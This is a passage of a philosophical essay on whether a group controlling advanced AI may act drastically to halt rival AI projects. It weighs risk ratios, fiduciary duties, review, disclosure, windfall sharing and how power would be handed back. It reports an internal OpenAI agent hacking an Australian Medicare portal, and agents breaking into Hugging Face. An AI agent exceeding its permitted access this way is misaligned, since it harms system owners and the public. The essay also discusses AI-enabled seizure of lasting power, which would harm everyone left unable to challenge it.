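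Philip Pettit's objection would apply even if the group were right and everyone knew it. Pettit thinks people are unfree whenever somebody has uncontrolled power to interfere with them, however kindly that person behaves. His best-known example is Nora in Ibsen's *A Doll's House*, whose husband lets her do nearly anything she likes. She is still unfree because he could stop letting her. Rost applies this to superintelligence, arguing that even a perfectly benevolent one would dominate people who had no effective way to challenge it. The same would be true of a few people who controlled one.

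Critics reply that on Pettit's view nobody is ever free, because their neighbours could always gang up on them. This objection has some merit, but neighbours would have to organise first, and some would refuse or call the police. A group whose AI had made other people's cooperation unnecessary would not face those obstacles.

### A worked example

Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI will cause human extinction. A group can act to lower the total risk to 10%, but 6 of those 10 percentage points would come from the chance that the action itself causes extinction, and 4 from the original danger. In another version, the total is still 10%, but 1 point comes from the action and 9 from the original danger.

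| | No action | Action adds 6 points | Action adds 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original danger | 20% | 4% | 9% |
| Danger from the action | 0% | 6% | 1% |
| Total | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Expected deaths among 8 billion people | 1.6 billion | 800 million | 800 million |
| Expected deaths caused by the group | 0 | 480 million | 80 million |

A consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, would act in both versions, because the group's action saves 800 million lives on average and, on this view, it doesn't matter who causes the remaining deaths. But a careful consequentialist would first ask whether the group had a better option. If helping governments agree on a halt would cut the total to 8%, the group should do that instead. A consequentialist might also oppose any general rule that allowed such acts, because groups that had misjudged the numbers would use it too.

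A contractualist who judges beforehand would probably also allow both versions, since the action halves each person's risk of dying. But people do not all face the same risks. Suppose an 85-year-old woman would live long enough to face only 2 percentage points of the original danger, while the danger from the action comes at once. In the 6-point version, her risk rises from 2% to 6.4%, so she has a complaint. If the group holds back, a child has a stronger complaint, because the child would lose a 10-point reduction in risk and has many more years of life at stake. The action is therefore still allowed, though it does not benefit everyone. In the 1-point version, the woman's risk falls slightly, to 1.9%, and nobody has a complaint of this kind.

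Contractualists who judge by outcomes have more trouble. If the action goes wrong, everyone can complain that the group killed them. If the group holds back and the original danger kills them, they can complain that it let them die. The loss is equally bad in both cases, so the verdict depends on how much worse it is to kill than to fail to save. Anyone who ignored probabilities entirely also could not tell 6 points from 1, which seems a serious flaw.

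The share matters most under the lesser-evil test. In the 6-point version, the group removes 16 points of danger by adding 6, a ratio of about 2.7 to 1. In the 1-point version, the ratio is 11 to 1. The trolley case has a ratio of 5 to 1. Philosophers do not agree on a required ratio, but many who would forbid the 6-point version could accept the 1-point version.

A republican in Pettit's sense would first ask who controls the group. Cutting the group's share of the risk to 1 point would make people safer from its mistakes, but they would still be subject to its power, so the objection to a self-appointed group remains. The same action might be acceptable from a body that people could challenge and dismiss, perhaps even if the total risk were 12%. But Pettit also treats freedom from domination as a goal to promote, and the dead have no freedom. A republican could therefore accept a brief,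 narrow act that left the group with no lasting power. Soares hopes for such an act, but few acts capable of stopping every AI project would leave a group with so little power.

### Whether holding back also imposes a risk

Nobody agreed to the 20% danger either, and most people had no say in whether companies should build powerful AI. The lack of consent counts against both options, so it is not by itself a sufficient reason to choose one over the other.

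Who imposes the danger still matters. Hansson points out that people take risks, run them or impose them on others, so risks do not simply exist. A developer that carries on building is imposing part of the 20%. An uninvolved group that could stop the developer and doesn't is failing to prevent a risk, which most non-consequentialists think is less serious than creating one. A government is somewhere in between, because its job is to protect people.

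Many would-be rescuers contribute to the risk themselves. If an AI company's own work accounts for 3 of the 20 points of risk, it can remove those by stopping that work, without endangering anyone else through a drastic act. Before it asks to impose another 6, it should at least explain why it has not stopped. It may have a good answer if its rivals would quickly take its place.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson makes a related argument for building AI. As Häggström reports, Aaronson would not halt development over an extinction risk below 2%, because other dangers could also destroy humanity and AI might help prevent them. Aaronson calls this threshold a person's "Faust parameter". Häggström replies that the risks add up if developers apply the limit to each new model separately. At 2% each, 35 releases would make extinction more likely than not. Treating the threshold as a personal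 choice is also a problem, because Aaronson would be accepting the 2% risk for everyone else.

### People who do not exist yet

Bostrom has estimated that 10¹⁶ people could live on Earth in the future. Counting them makes every figure in the example far larger, but it does not change the comparison between 20% and 10% as long as every catastrophe is extinction. It makes an enormous difference when the group would certainly harm people now. Cutting extinction risk by one percentage point saves 80 million present people on average, so it could not justify killing 100 million of them. If future people count equally, the same cut saves 100 trillion lives on average, and the calculation favors the killing. For anyone not already committed to consequentialism, that is a good reason not to decide by the calculation alone.

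Contractualists have the opposite difficulty, because if humanity goes extinct, the people who would have been born never exist and so cannot complain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some acts that affect who comes into existence seem wrong even though they wrong nobody, which suggests that more matters than individual complaints. Nagy (2022) describes fairness to future generations as a guiding principle of international law on which nobody can yet base a direct claim, though climate cases may change that.

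Future people also have a stake in who holds power. If a group prevented extinction by setting up a regime that nobody could ever remove, future people would exist but would live under rulers they could not challenge. Every generation makes some decisions for the next, but the next can usually undo many of them.

### When people disagree about the danger

The example assumes that the original danger is 20%. Suppose each version of the action removes a fixed proportion of the danger, however large the danger is. The 6-point version then makes people safer only if the original danger is above 7.5%, and the 1-point version only if it is above about 1.8%. If the original danger were 1%, the 6-point version would raise the total to 6.2% and the 1-point version would raise it to 1.45%.

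A group may therefore sometimes act even when people disagree about the risk. If estimates ranged from 5% to 50%, everyone could accept that the action adding 1 point made them safer, while still disagreeing about the one adding 6. Most of the AI researchers in the 2023 survey put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 10%. On those figures, a group would have trouble showing that adding 6 points was safe, but would find it much easier to show that adding 1 point was.

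It would also have to show that its share really was 1 point, and experts sometimes forget that they might be wrong. Hansson imagines checking a revolver and concluding that it is empty. If someone points it at his head and asks to pull the trigger, he can still sensibly say no. Häggström thinks developers should have to prove that the risk is small before they release a model, and the same burden should fall on a group that wants to stop them. A single stubborn sceptic should not be able to block a rescue, but the group needs evidence that competent outsiders can check, including those who do not already share its fears.

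## What the group would owe to everyone else

Even a group that could prove its plan made everyone safer would have duties to other people while it carried the plan out. Proposals written for powerful states and companies suggest six:

- to weigh everyone's interests alike, including those of its opponents and of people not yet born
- to show that it tried the alternatives
- to do no more than the danger requires
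- to submit to judgment afterwards
- to tell outsiders what it knows and what it is doing
- to share its gains and compensate the people it harms

It would also have to give up its power once the danger had passed, which raises problems of its own.

### Acting in other people's name

OpenAI claims a fiduciary duty to humanity in its Charter. In their 2016 book *Fiduciaries of Humanity*, the law professors Evan Criddle and Evan Fox-Decent worked out what such a duty would mean for states. *The Internal Morality of International Law* (Fox-Decent and Criddle, 2018) restates the theory as two principles.

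Under the prohibition on unilateralism, nobody may dictate terms to a party of equal standing. This rules out using people merely as a means, and also holding arbitrary power over them, even if the holder never abuses it. The objection to unabused power is close to Pettit's objection to benevolent masters. States exist partly to stop strong individuals from dictating to weak ones, but a state can dictate too. So under the fiduciary criterion, a public action is legitimate only if people can understand it as taken in the name of, or on behalf of, everyone subject to it. Health warnings on cigarette packets pass this test even though they limit free expression, while torture fails because it can't be understood as done on the prisoner's behalf.

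A government that acts for others must resist corruption, treat like cases alike and give due regard to people's legitimate interests. Some of these duties extend to foreigners. Fox-Decent and Criddle think states are joint stewards of the earth's surface, on condition that together they protect refugees. Otherwise a person in exile would be trespassing wherever she stood. By similar reasoning, a group with a technology that could kill everyone owes something to people in countries it has never dealt with.

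The fiduciary theory gives a self-appointed group duties without authorising it to act. It authorises states, and a private company that imposes its will on others breaks the prohibition on unilateralism even if it behaves well afterwards. The fiduciary criterion is also easy to meet, since almost any plan to prevent extinction, even a foolish one, can be described as acting for humanity. Fox-Decent and Criddle do not claim that meeting their principles is enough to oblige others to obey. Humanity also can't take its trustee to court, as the beneficiary of an ordinary trust can.

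### Counting everyone

A group could show that it was weighing everyone's interests equally by publishing an estimate of who would bear the harm from its plan. The estimate would have to give the life of someone in Shanghai, or of someone who works for a rival, the same value as a life in San Francisco. The group could also pay someone to argue for people who cannot speak for themselves. Since 2016, Wales has had a commissioner for future generations, who can review what public bodies do and make recommendations but cannot block a decision.

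The main objection is again that the interests of future people, counted equally, could outweigh almost any harm to people now. But giving due regard to someone's interests is different from adding those interests to a total, and Fox-Decent and Criddle's ban on using people merely as a means would rule out sacrificing people now for the sake of future people.

*The Preventive Use of Force* (Buchanan and Keohane 2004) starts from the human rights of all persons but lets a government give limited priority to its own nation. That seems reasonable for a government whose citizens elected it partly for that purpose, but much less so for a company, whose nearest equivalent to citizens is its shareholders.

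### Trying the alternatives and staying within limits

Equals who disagree should negotiate in good faith and, if that fails, go to an impartial third party. This is why the group has a duty to try alternatives. A company could fulfil this duty by publishing dated offers, so that outsiders could see who had refused. For example, it could promise to stop training models above a certain size if four named rivals did the same and let inspectors check.

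The obvious way to cheat is to make an offer nobody could accept, and the rival American and Soviet plans of 1946 came close to that. A group should therefore ask whether it would accept its own terms if it were behind its rivals. Defenders of quick action will object that proposing a halt takes time and warns the target. The warning is a real disadvantage if the target could hide or strike back, but a group can propose a halt for years without revealing how it would act if the proposal failed.

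The group's permission to act comes from the danger, so it has a duty to do no more than the danger requires. A group worried about superintelligence, for example, has no reason to interfere with a hospital's diagnostic software. The group would therefore announce what it was trying to prevent and the conditions under which it would stop. It would also prefer reversible measures, such as switching off a rival's chips rather than melting them.

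Fear makes this duty hard to keep. *Grasping neither war nor peace* (Banta 2018) quotes the legal scholar Harold Koh, who argues that people who expect a deadly attack have no incentive to calibrate their response, because their best bet is to use maximum force so that the attacker gives in quickly. The philosopher David Luban points out that the people under attack cannot know that their attacker will stop where it promised to. They may fight on even if the promise was sincere, so a group that announces limits should also give outsiders some way to check that it is keeping them.

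### Judgment before and after the act

Buchanan and Keohane wrote their essay around the time of the American invasion of Iraq. They define preventive force as military action against harm that is neither happening nor imminent, which would cover most pivotal acts by a state. On the usual reading of the law, a state may use such force only if the Security Council authorises it. One veto can therefore stop a justified action, and the states that propose or approve a bad one face no penalty. Buchanan and Keohane would change both by means of the following steps:

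1. A state that wants to act signs a contract with a diverse group of other states.
2. It presents its evidence to the Security Council before it acts.
3. It agrees in advance that an impartial body will evaluate the action afterwards.
4. The evaluators check whether supporters and opponents told the truth beforehand, and whether the force was proportionate.
5. Sanctions follow for whichever side the evaluation goes against.

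If the Council blocked the action, the state could take its case to a coalition of democracies with similar procedures. Unusually, opponents would be accountable too. If the evaluators found that the danger had been real, states that did not take part might have to pay for reconstruction.

Buchanan and Keohane anticipated that a powerful state might refuse to pay if the review went against it. They suggest putting assets in escrow beforehand, as the United States and Iran did in 1981 when they settled the hostage crisis. They contrast their scheme with Article 51 of the UN Charter, under which a state that uses force in self-defence reports on itself and faces no stated consequence if the report is unfavourable. AI companies mostly investigate their own accidents on similar terms.

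Critics doubt the scheme would restrain anyone. According to Banta, Luban feared that a general rule allowing preventive wars would license too many of them, while others thought that only something close to a world government could enforce it. Banta imagines the Iraq war going through these procedures and concludes that they would not have reduced the harm that followed by enough. *Governing the Preventive Use of Force* (2005) objects that the target has not yet done what would make it liable to attack. This objection is weaker for AI, because a developer whose next training run might kill everyone is already imposing a risk.

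A company has no seat at the United Nations, so it would have to either get its home government to bring the case or sign a contract with a standing panel of states. The company would submit its evidence about the rival project, its estimates of the chance of catastrophe with and without the act, and the offers the rival had refused.

The group would also have to put up a great deal of money, which it would lose if caught being dishonest. Suppose a dishonest company could gain $100 billion by shutting down its rivals, and the reviewers had a 50% chance of catching its exaggerations. To deter the fraud, the deposit would have to exceed $200 billion, over twice what Anthropic raised when it went public. A group that controls superintelligence may also have little use for money, so it would be better to have it hand over something it would still need, such as the cryptographic keys to some of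 its data centres.

The review would be harder than one after a war. If the act succeeded, the catastrophe would not happen, and the best evidence that it would have happened might be on the hardware the group destroyed. The group should therefore preserve its rival's models and records and let someone else guard them. Reviewers could not refute a claim that the risk had been 20%, but they could judge whether that estimate was reasonable given the evidence at the time. Sanctions also cannot deter governments from wrongly blocking the act if blocking it would lead to extinction.

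### Openness and secrecy

The legal philosopher Lon Fuller, whose work Fox-Decent and Criddle build on, listed eight conditions that rules must meet to count as law. For example, they must be general, public, intelligible and possible to obey, and officials must apply them as announced. Fuller thought nobody could have a moral obligation to obey a secret rule. A group that stops other people's work has to tell them what it forbids, or they cannot comply. People also need to know about a danger to protect themselves from it.

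The objection to disclosure is that it can spread the danger. A published recipe for a pathogen helps anyone who wants to make it. Even the news that something is possible can help, since after Hiroshima every government knew that an atomic bomb would work. Silence can also reveal secret work, as when Flyorov noticed that Western physicists had stopped publishing on fission.

A group can avoid much of the conflict by separating what it does from how its technology works. It can publish the rules it enforces, the accidents it has had and its estimate of the risk without teaching anyone to build the technology. Evidence that a method is dangerous is harder to publish safely, because it often shows how to use the method. Anthropic's redactions from METR's report are an example.

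| | Full publication | Disclosure to governments | Sworn inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can check the group | Anyone, including its harshest critics | Officials with clearance | A few specialists |
| How the danger could spread | Anyone can copy the method | A government may build the technology or lose the secret to spies | An inspector may leak it |
| Main way the check fails | The group leaves out what matters | Officials want the technology or fear embarrassment | The group chooses the inspectors or limits what they see |
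| Most suitable for | Rules, accidents and risk estimates | Threats to a particular country | Model weights, methods and raw test results |

Full publication lets outsiders find the group's mistakes. Software security has a useful compromise, in which researchers tell a manufacturer about a flaw privately and publish it after a fixed period, often 90 days. The deadline keeps the manufacturer from hiding the flaw. This works for flaws that someone can fix, but a dangerous pathogen would still be dangerous after the deadline. Voluntary publication also often lacks detail. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that AI incident databases usually omit sensitive information such as an agent's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out as it works), which could help investigators find the cause.

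Governments can act on what they learn, and some answer to voters. But they may also want the technology, as Szilard's colleagues found when their own government turned fission into a weapon. If a company tells only its own government, it gives that country an advantage over the others, and if it tells all governments, the secret will probably get out. If each person who knows a secret had an independent 1% chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of a leak that year would be about 5% with five people and about 87% with 200.

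Using sworn inspectors limits how many people see confidential information. Staff of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons sign secrecy agreements, so they can inspect factories without exposing trade secrets. The public still has to trust the inspectors, and that trust can be misplaced. In the 1990s, American intelligence used the UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military.

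Inspectors are also of limited use if the group sets their terms. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI brought in two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI limited the review to roughly the week of the breach and left out a separate compromise of its own infrastructure. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI conceded in its own report that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. Inspectors who chose their own scope would probably have wanted to know what else the company had missed.

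For the most dangerous material, inspectors are probably the best of the three options, provided that someone outside the group appoints them and they choose what to examine. They should be free to publish their verdict and to say publicly if the group refused to show them something. They also need a public authority to alert if they find an emergency. The other two options are still needed, because people need to know the rules, and a government needs to know when the group has harmed its citizens or broken into its computers.

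### What OpenAI told Australia

Early on 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models was researching medical spending in Australia. After it failed to get non-public data from one government institute, it hacked into a Medicare statistics portal belonging to another agency, Services Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of messages that the government released to parliament.

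OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. It waited another 29 days to tell anyone in Australia. On 10 September it emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public, where staff found the message almost 36 hours later. The news took nine days to reach the office of the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, who announced it several days after that.

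OpenAI says that its models "took actions we did not intend" and that it found the breach while reviewing billions of past agent runs. Its email said that the model had run commands on the server without a password, read parts of internal files and created a small test file. OpenAI had found no evidence that the model saw patient records, deleted anything or kept its access. It explained the vulnerability and offered to brief the agency.

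The government accepted that no personal data had leaked but objected to how it found out. Albanese said that OpenAI took "way too long" to notify the government and that the way it did so was also unacceptable, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). Officials were not confident that they knew what the agent had done until OpenAI gave them a technical briefing on 22 September. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the delay utterly unacceptable but the impact "relatively minor", according to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026). He also said that the system had not been compromised in any way, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's email. A taskforce is examining whether the breach was illegal.

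The government has the better case about the 29 days OpenAI took to tell Services Australia about the flaw. OpenAI had a good reason not to publish the flaw before it was fixed, but only Services Australia could fix it, so withholding it from the agency protected nobody. European law gives companies 72 hours to tell a regulator about most breaches of personal data. That rule did not apply here, but OpenAI took almost ten times as long.

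OpenAI deserves some credit for looking for breaches. It found one that no Australian agency had noticed and reported it voluntarily. If governments punish companies that report breaches and never catch the ones that don't look for them, companies will look less. A law could account for this by setting a low penalty for breaches that are reported promptly and a much higher one for those that are reported late or concealed.

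The Australian government was not entirely open either. Information Age found that government staff worried OpenAI might announce the breach before the government was ready to. A group that reports a breach only to a government cannot be sure the public will hear about it soon.

### Sharing gains and paying for harm

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes that AI companies commit to sharing extraordinary profits. It cites as a precedent the mining company that supplied uranium from the Belgian Congo during the development of the atomic bomb. The company made embarrassingly large profits, and in 1946 it offered the colonial government a cheque for social welfare, worth between $22 million and $109 million in 2015 dollars. The governor declined because he did not want to draw attention to the size of the profits.

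An AI company would owe the public a share of very large profits because the public bears much of the risk of AI and has helped pay for its development through basic research and the education of engineers. The company would sign a binding contract before it knew whether it would earn that much. The amount it owed would depend on its annual pre-tax profit as a share of the world's total output. The rates would work like income tax brackets, with each rate applying only to the profit within its range.

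O'Keefe and colleagues work through a company that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars):

| Slice of profit, as a share of world output | Profit in the slice | Rate | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | $268 billion | 0% | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | $2,412 billion | 1% | $24.12 billion |
| 1% to 10% | $2,320 billion | 20% | $464 billion |
| Above 10% | $0 | 50% | $0 |
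| **Total** | **$5,000 billion** | | **$488.12 billion** |

The company would give away just under 10% of its profit, or about $49 for each person in a world of ten billion. Substantial payments would begin when its annual profit reached 1% of world output, which today is more than $1 trillion and more than any company has ever earned in a year.

Signing early is cheap because the windfall is unlikely. If a company had a 1% chance of reaching that profit by 2060 and would then pay the same sum every year forever, the promise would cost it about $649 million at a 10% discount rate. A large company could afford that to win the goodwill of its staff and the public. But the cost rises as the windfall becomes more likely, so the companies most likely to earn it will become less willing to sign.

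O'Keefe and colleagues take several objections seriously. Investors might prefer a rival that had not signed the clause. Companies might shift profits to subsidiaries, though the contract could cover those too. Governments could tax the profits instead, with more democratic authority, but most of that money would go to the taxing country's own citizens. The clause also distributes only money and leaves control of the technology in private hands.

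It also would not compensate anyone for harm. In the same example, a company that crippled its rivals, blacked out a city and earned $200 billion that year would owe nothing, because its profit would be below 0.1% of world output. Compensation must depend on the damage, and the money must be available whether or not the company is profitable. The United States requires the owners of nuclear reactors to carry insurance and to contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident. A similar fund for AI could pay the families of patients who died in the blackout, even if reviewers later found the act justified.

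### Which duties outsiders could enforce

A company rich enough to owe a windfall would be one of the most powerful organisations in the world. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that it might use its wealth and technology to defeat lawsuits, or to bribe and threaten judges. They suggest giving the body that distributes the money a stake in the company, and access to any AI that would help the company in court. These measures would strengthen the plaintiff but would be useless if the company ignored the verdict.

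Outsiders therefore have to get most of what they want before the group becomes stronger than them. Banta reports that Buchanan thinks powerful states would accept review because they want allies and credibility. AI companies have more pressing needs, including chips, electricity, investors and permission to operate. While they depend on others for these, a government could refuse to approve a company's drastic plan without a record of serious offers to its rivals, and chip makers could sell only to companies that admitted inspectors. Money already in escrow could pay for compensation even if the group later stopped cooperating, as long as the group had no power over the people holding it.

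The duty to stay within limits is harder to enforce, because outsiders who see that a group has gone too far can stop it only if they have kept control of something it needs. They could hold a review without the group's consent if someone outside the group had the evidence, but they could not impose a penalty larger than the assets outsiders held.

Equal concern for everyone depends mostly on the group's goodwill. Outsiders can check a published estimate for obvious bias, but they cannot make the group care about its opponents. People not yet born cannot sue the group, refuse to sell it chips or vote against it, and a commissioner who spoke for them would have only as much influence as the group allowed.

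The duty to inform depends on goodwill more than it seems to, because nobody can punish a failure they don't know about. Australia could threaten prosecution and plan new laws once it learned of the breach, but for 83 days it didn't know one had happened. OpenAI told the government anyway, perhaps from conscience and perhaps because it wanted to keep doing business there. A group that no longer needed customers or allies would have only conscience as a reason to tell anyone.

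## How the group would give the decision back

Defenders of emergency action promise that it will be temporary. In Soares's version, the group would end the danger and then leave the future to everyone else. Many people who could accept that would never accept a permanent government. Anyone who makes this promise has to say what the group would give up, who would receive it, and what would happen if the group changed its mind.

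### What there would be to hand back

A group that had stopped every other AI project would control the means of enforcing that halt, including the most capable AI and probably the supply of chips. It could also decide major questions, such as whether AI systems may vote or who may claim other planets, but it could leave those alone from the first day. The means of enforcement would be harder to give up, because the danger would return once nobody enforced the halt.

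Existing governments are the obvious ones to take the decision back, but giving them all a copy of the AI would restart the race with better technology, and giving only one a copy could make it ruler of the world. A new world body could take over enforcement, but someone would first have to decide who sits on it and how they vote. Some writers, like Soares, would leave the largest decisions to a process of reflection.

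### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed asking a superintelligence to work out what humanity would want. Suppose Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is box A. His *volition*, in Yudkowsky's sense, is box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. The proposal extends this idea to everyone alive:

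1. The AI builds a model of each person's mind.
2. It predicts what each person would want if they knew more, thought faster, had become more like the person they wish to be, and had matured in other people's company.
3. It looks for wishes that agree. A strong, settled wish held by 10% of people can outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%.
4. Where it cannot predict what people would want, it leaves their options open. If humanity's wishes are too chaotic to predict at all, it shuts down safely.
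5. It acts on the wishes that remain, which might include replacing the whole procedure with something else, such as a constitution.

Yudkowsky wanted to keep the programmers from ruling the world, since he saw them as "ordinary shmucks" who deserve no more votes than anyone else. He asked what advice he would give to al-Qaeda programmers who were building a superintelligence and sincerely feared making a mistake. He would want them to consult a wiser version of everyone, so he thought he should do the same.

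He also conceded the main objection, writing that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." Somebody has to choose whose wishes count. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* counts all living humans equally and leaves out animals and the dead, though the living could decide to include them. A commenter there replied that other people would prefer to count future generations, or to weight people by their present influence. Equal weights would also take influence away from nearly every researcher, investor and regulator involved, so they could cause the conflict they are meant to avoid.

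The rule for combining people's wishes can change the result completely. Arbital had suggested a bargaining model of Bostrom's in which a randomly chosen person becomes dictator if people cannot agree. Thomas Cederborg pointed out that this could go very badly if 1% of people truly wanted everyone else to suffer. Suppose the other 99% value a good future at 1 and the future that the 1% want at −100. A random dictator would then give the majority 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100, or −0.01, on average. Even a future worth nothing to them would be better than that, so the 1% could demand almost everything. Yudkowsky accepted this in 2023 and added that anyone who could not reliably spot such flaws, possibly including himself, was not smart enough to carry out the scheme.

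By then the proposal had become a plan for handing over power. Arbital describes it as something a project could agree in advance to do with its second AI, after a more limited one had ended the immediate danger. The programmers might want to check the result before acting on it, but checking would tempt them to overrule whatever shocked them, much as ancient Greeks who looked at our values might have been horrified by the lack of glorious deaths in battle. Arbital's compromise is to let one person see the result and answer only yes or no.

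Arbital also suggests a veto for the people who contributed to the project. The AI would predict how the contributors would judge humanity's choice after reflection, weighting each by their contribution. If they rejected it, the AI would try again, leaving out the parts of people's wishes that would ignore everyone else if they had the power. If they rejected that version too, the AI would shut down. The veto might prevent a terrible outcome if, for example, most people wanted to own sentient slaves. But a group that keeps this veto has not fully given the decision back.

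Outsiders also could not check the AI's answer. If people objected to it, the AI's operators could reply that the objectors would agree if they knew more. Yudkowsky himself wrote that nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred protests. He thought a superintelligence would be different because it could predict Fred far better, but Fred would see little difference between the two.

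### The long reflection

MacAskill, a philosopher at Oxford when he developed the idea, would have AI systems offer arguments while humans decide what is right. In interviews collected in *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020), he says it would be reckless to tell a superintelligence to find out what is right and then do it. Humans might pass more of the judgement to AI over a very long time.

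The plan has three stages. Humanity first reduces the risk of extinction almost to zero. Ord considers this urgent and, according to Felix Stocker's *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, puts the risk this century at one in six. People then spend a long time working out what is valuable, while keeping as many options open as they can. They take irreversible steps, such as settling other star systems, only after that. Ord suggested centuries for the middle stage, and MacAskill has mentioned both 10,000 years and a million. He thinks this would be short compared with the billions of years humanity might last, like a person spending a few minutes choosing a career.

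In *'Long reflection' is crazy bad idea*, the economist Robin Hanson (2021) thinks a long reflection would need a world government. He argues that countless small choices add up within decades to changes that are too hard to reverse, and that preventing this for centuries would take far more intrusive control than preventing a nuclear war. People would grow used to a static world and might come to think it ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could stop it from ending, and the regime might last forever.

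Readers disagreed about this in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, an online discussion of the essay. One thought that even an endless reflection would be better than extinction. Another suggested forbidding only changes that are impossible to reverse and allowing those that are just very hard to reverse. That would help, but people would still dispute which changes to forbid. If scientists learned to stop ageing, for instance, a world authority would find it very hard to let people die without the treatment while philosophers discussed whether an ageless society was a good idea. Hanson's objection is probably right for a reflection lasting thousands of years, but much less likely to be right for delaying a few specific steps by a decade or two.

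Lukas Gloor, quoted by MichaelA, objects that if careful, modest altruists control the future and are willing to change course, most of the worst outcomes have already been avoided. A plan to reflect later therefore helps most when the need for it is smallest. If those in power are neither careful nor modest, they will not carry out the plan. The same objection applies to emergency action.

### Viatopia and a coalition with a deadline

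MacAskill (2026) has since broadened the idea in *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, which uses "viatopia" for a society that is on course for an excellent future but has not chosen which one. More precisely, its expected value is at least half that of a guarantee of the best future people could feasibly reach. Such a society would be rich and very unlikely to suffer a catastrophe, would keep many futures possible, and would be organised so that better arguments tended to win. This stage might be short, because superintelligence could do a great deal of thinking quickly.

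One objection is that people disagree about which arguments are better. Wei Dai, a commenter on the essay, thinks settling this would take a breakthrough in understanding how philosophy should work. Another commenter, David Mathers, asks why people who are bad at describing utopia would be better at describing viatopia. MacAskill can answer that a lost hiker who doesn't know the way home still knows to climb to higher ground. This answer works for avoiding war, which nearly everyone wants to do, but less well for deciding who would run the debates.

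Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) is more specific about who would hold power in the meantime. If AI progress were fast enough, the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government. MacAskill and Hadshar would therefore prefer an interim coalition of democracies to a company, a single country or the whole world. One of their reasons is that moving from one ruler to 100 million represented people improves representation by eight orders of magnitude, while moving from hundreds of millions to eight billion adds only one more order of magnitude. They also cite surveys in which 64% of people across 24 countries approved of rule by a strong leader or the military, compared with only 31% in the countries most likely to join the coalition. Even if a coalition did make better decisions, the billions of people it leaves out could still ask Estlund's question about what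 makes it boss.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) includes a draft treaty for such a coalition, though MacAskill presents it as a rough proposal. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. MacAskill calls this list "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population" but thinks it may be the only feasible one.

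The United States would have 52% of the votes, so it could make most decisions alone. Major decisions, such as what values to give the AI, would require two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. The members would replace the arrangement within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever came first.

The draft's weakness is that it does not say what happens if the deadline passes without a replacement treaty. The United States could block any replacement, because amending the treaty is a major decision. MacAskill's model is Intelsat, the international satellite organisation, which is a fairly encouraging precedent. Its members signed an interim agreement in 1964 that gave the American company Comsat more than half of the votes. They hoped to replace it by 1970 and did so in 1973, with a limit of 40% on any one member's vote. But the United States needed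 partners for satellite calls, since a call to France requires a ground station there, and a country with superintelligence might not need partners.

### The Roman dictatorship

The best-known example of temporary absolute power is the dictatorship of the early Roman Republic. One of the two consuls, Rome's chief magistrates, named a dictator, normally after the Senate had asked for one. The dictator received a particular task, such as fighting a war, and had to leave office when he finished it, or after six months at most. In the traditional story, Cincinnatus left his farm in 458 BC, defeated an invading tribe and resigned after about two weeks. Livy wrote that account more than 400 years later, so the details are doubtful. But Romans appointed dozens of dictators over the three centuries to 202 BC, and there is no record of one keeping the office by force.

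Much of this success came from the dictator's dependence on other people. The consuls and the Senate stayed in place, and the Senate controlled the money. His soldiers were mostly farmers who wanted to go home, and he would soon be living again among nobles who expected their own turns in office. It was also easy to see when the tasks were finished. Some dictators were appointed only to hold an election or hammer a ceremonial nail into a temple wall.

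By the first century BC, many soldiers served for years and looked to their general for land and money. Sulla led such an army into Rome in 88 BC and won a civil war in 82. An assembly then made him dictator, with no time limit, to write laws and restore order to the state. He published lists of enemies whom anyone could kill. He stepped down within about three years, and politicians had undone much of his constitution by 70 BC, but he had shown that a general with a loyal army could take the office.

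Caesar first held the dictatorship for 11 days in 49 BC, to run elections. He then received it for a year, for ten years and finally for life, and senators murdered him a few weeks later. According to the biographer Suetonius, Caesar said that Sulla had not known his ABC when he resigned as dictator. Augustus avoided the title and took his main powers for ten years at a time, but the Senate kept renewing them until he died four decades later.

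A group with a decisive lead in AI would be closer to Sulla's position than to Cincinnatus's, because it would not need the cooperation of the people who wanted it to step down. Its task would also have no clear end. Romans could see that an invading army had gone, but people may disagree for decades about whether AI has stopped being dangerous.

### What modern emergency powers do

About nine in ten constitutions now include emergency powers. The economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt scored constitutions by how easily a government can declare an emergency and how much extra power it then gains. In a 2022 study of natural disasters, they found that more people died where the constitution gave the government more extra power, even after allowing for the disaster's severity. Basic rights suffered more where an emergency was easier to declare. Bjørnskov and Voigt had not expected the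 result on deaths, and they think the most likely explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext for gaining power.

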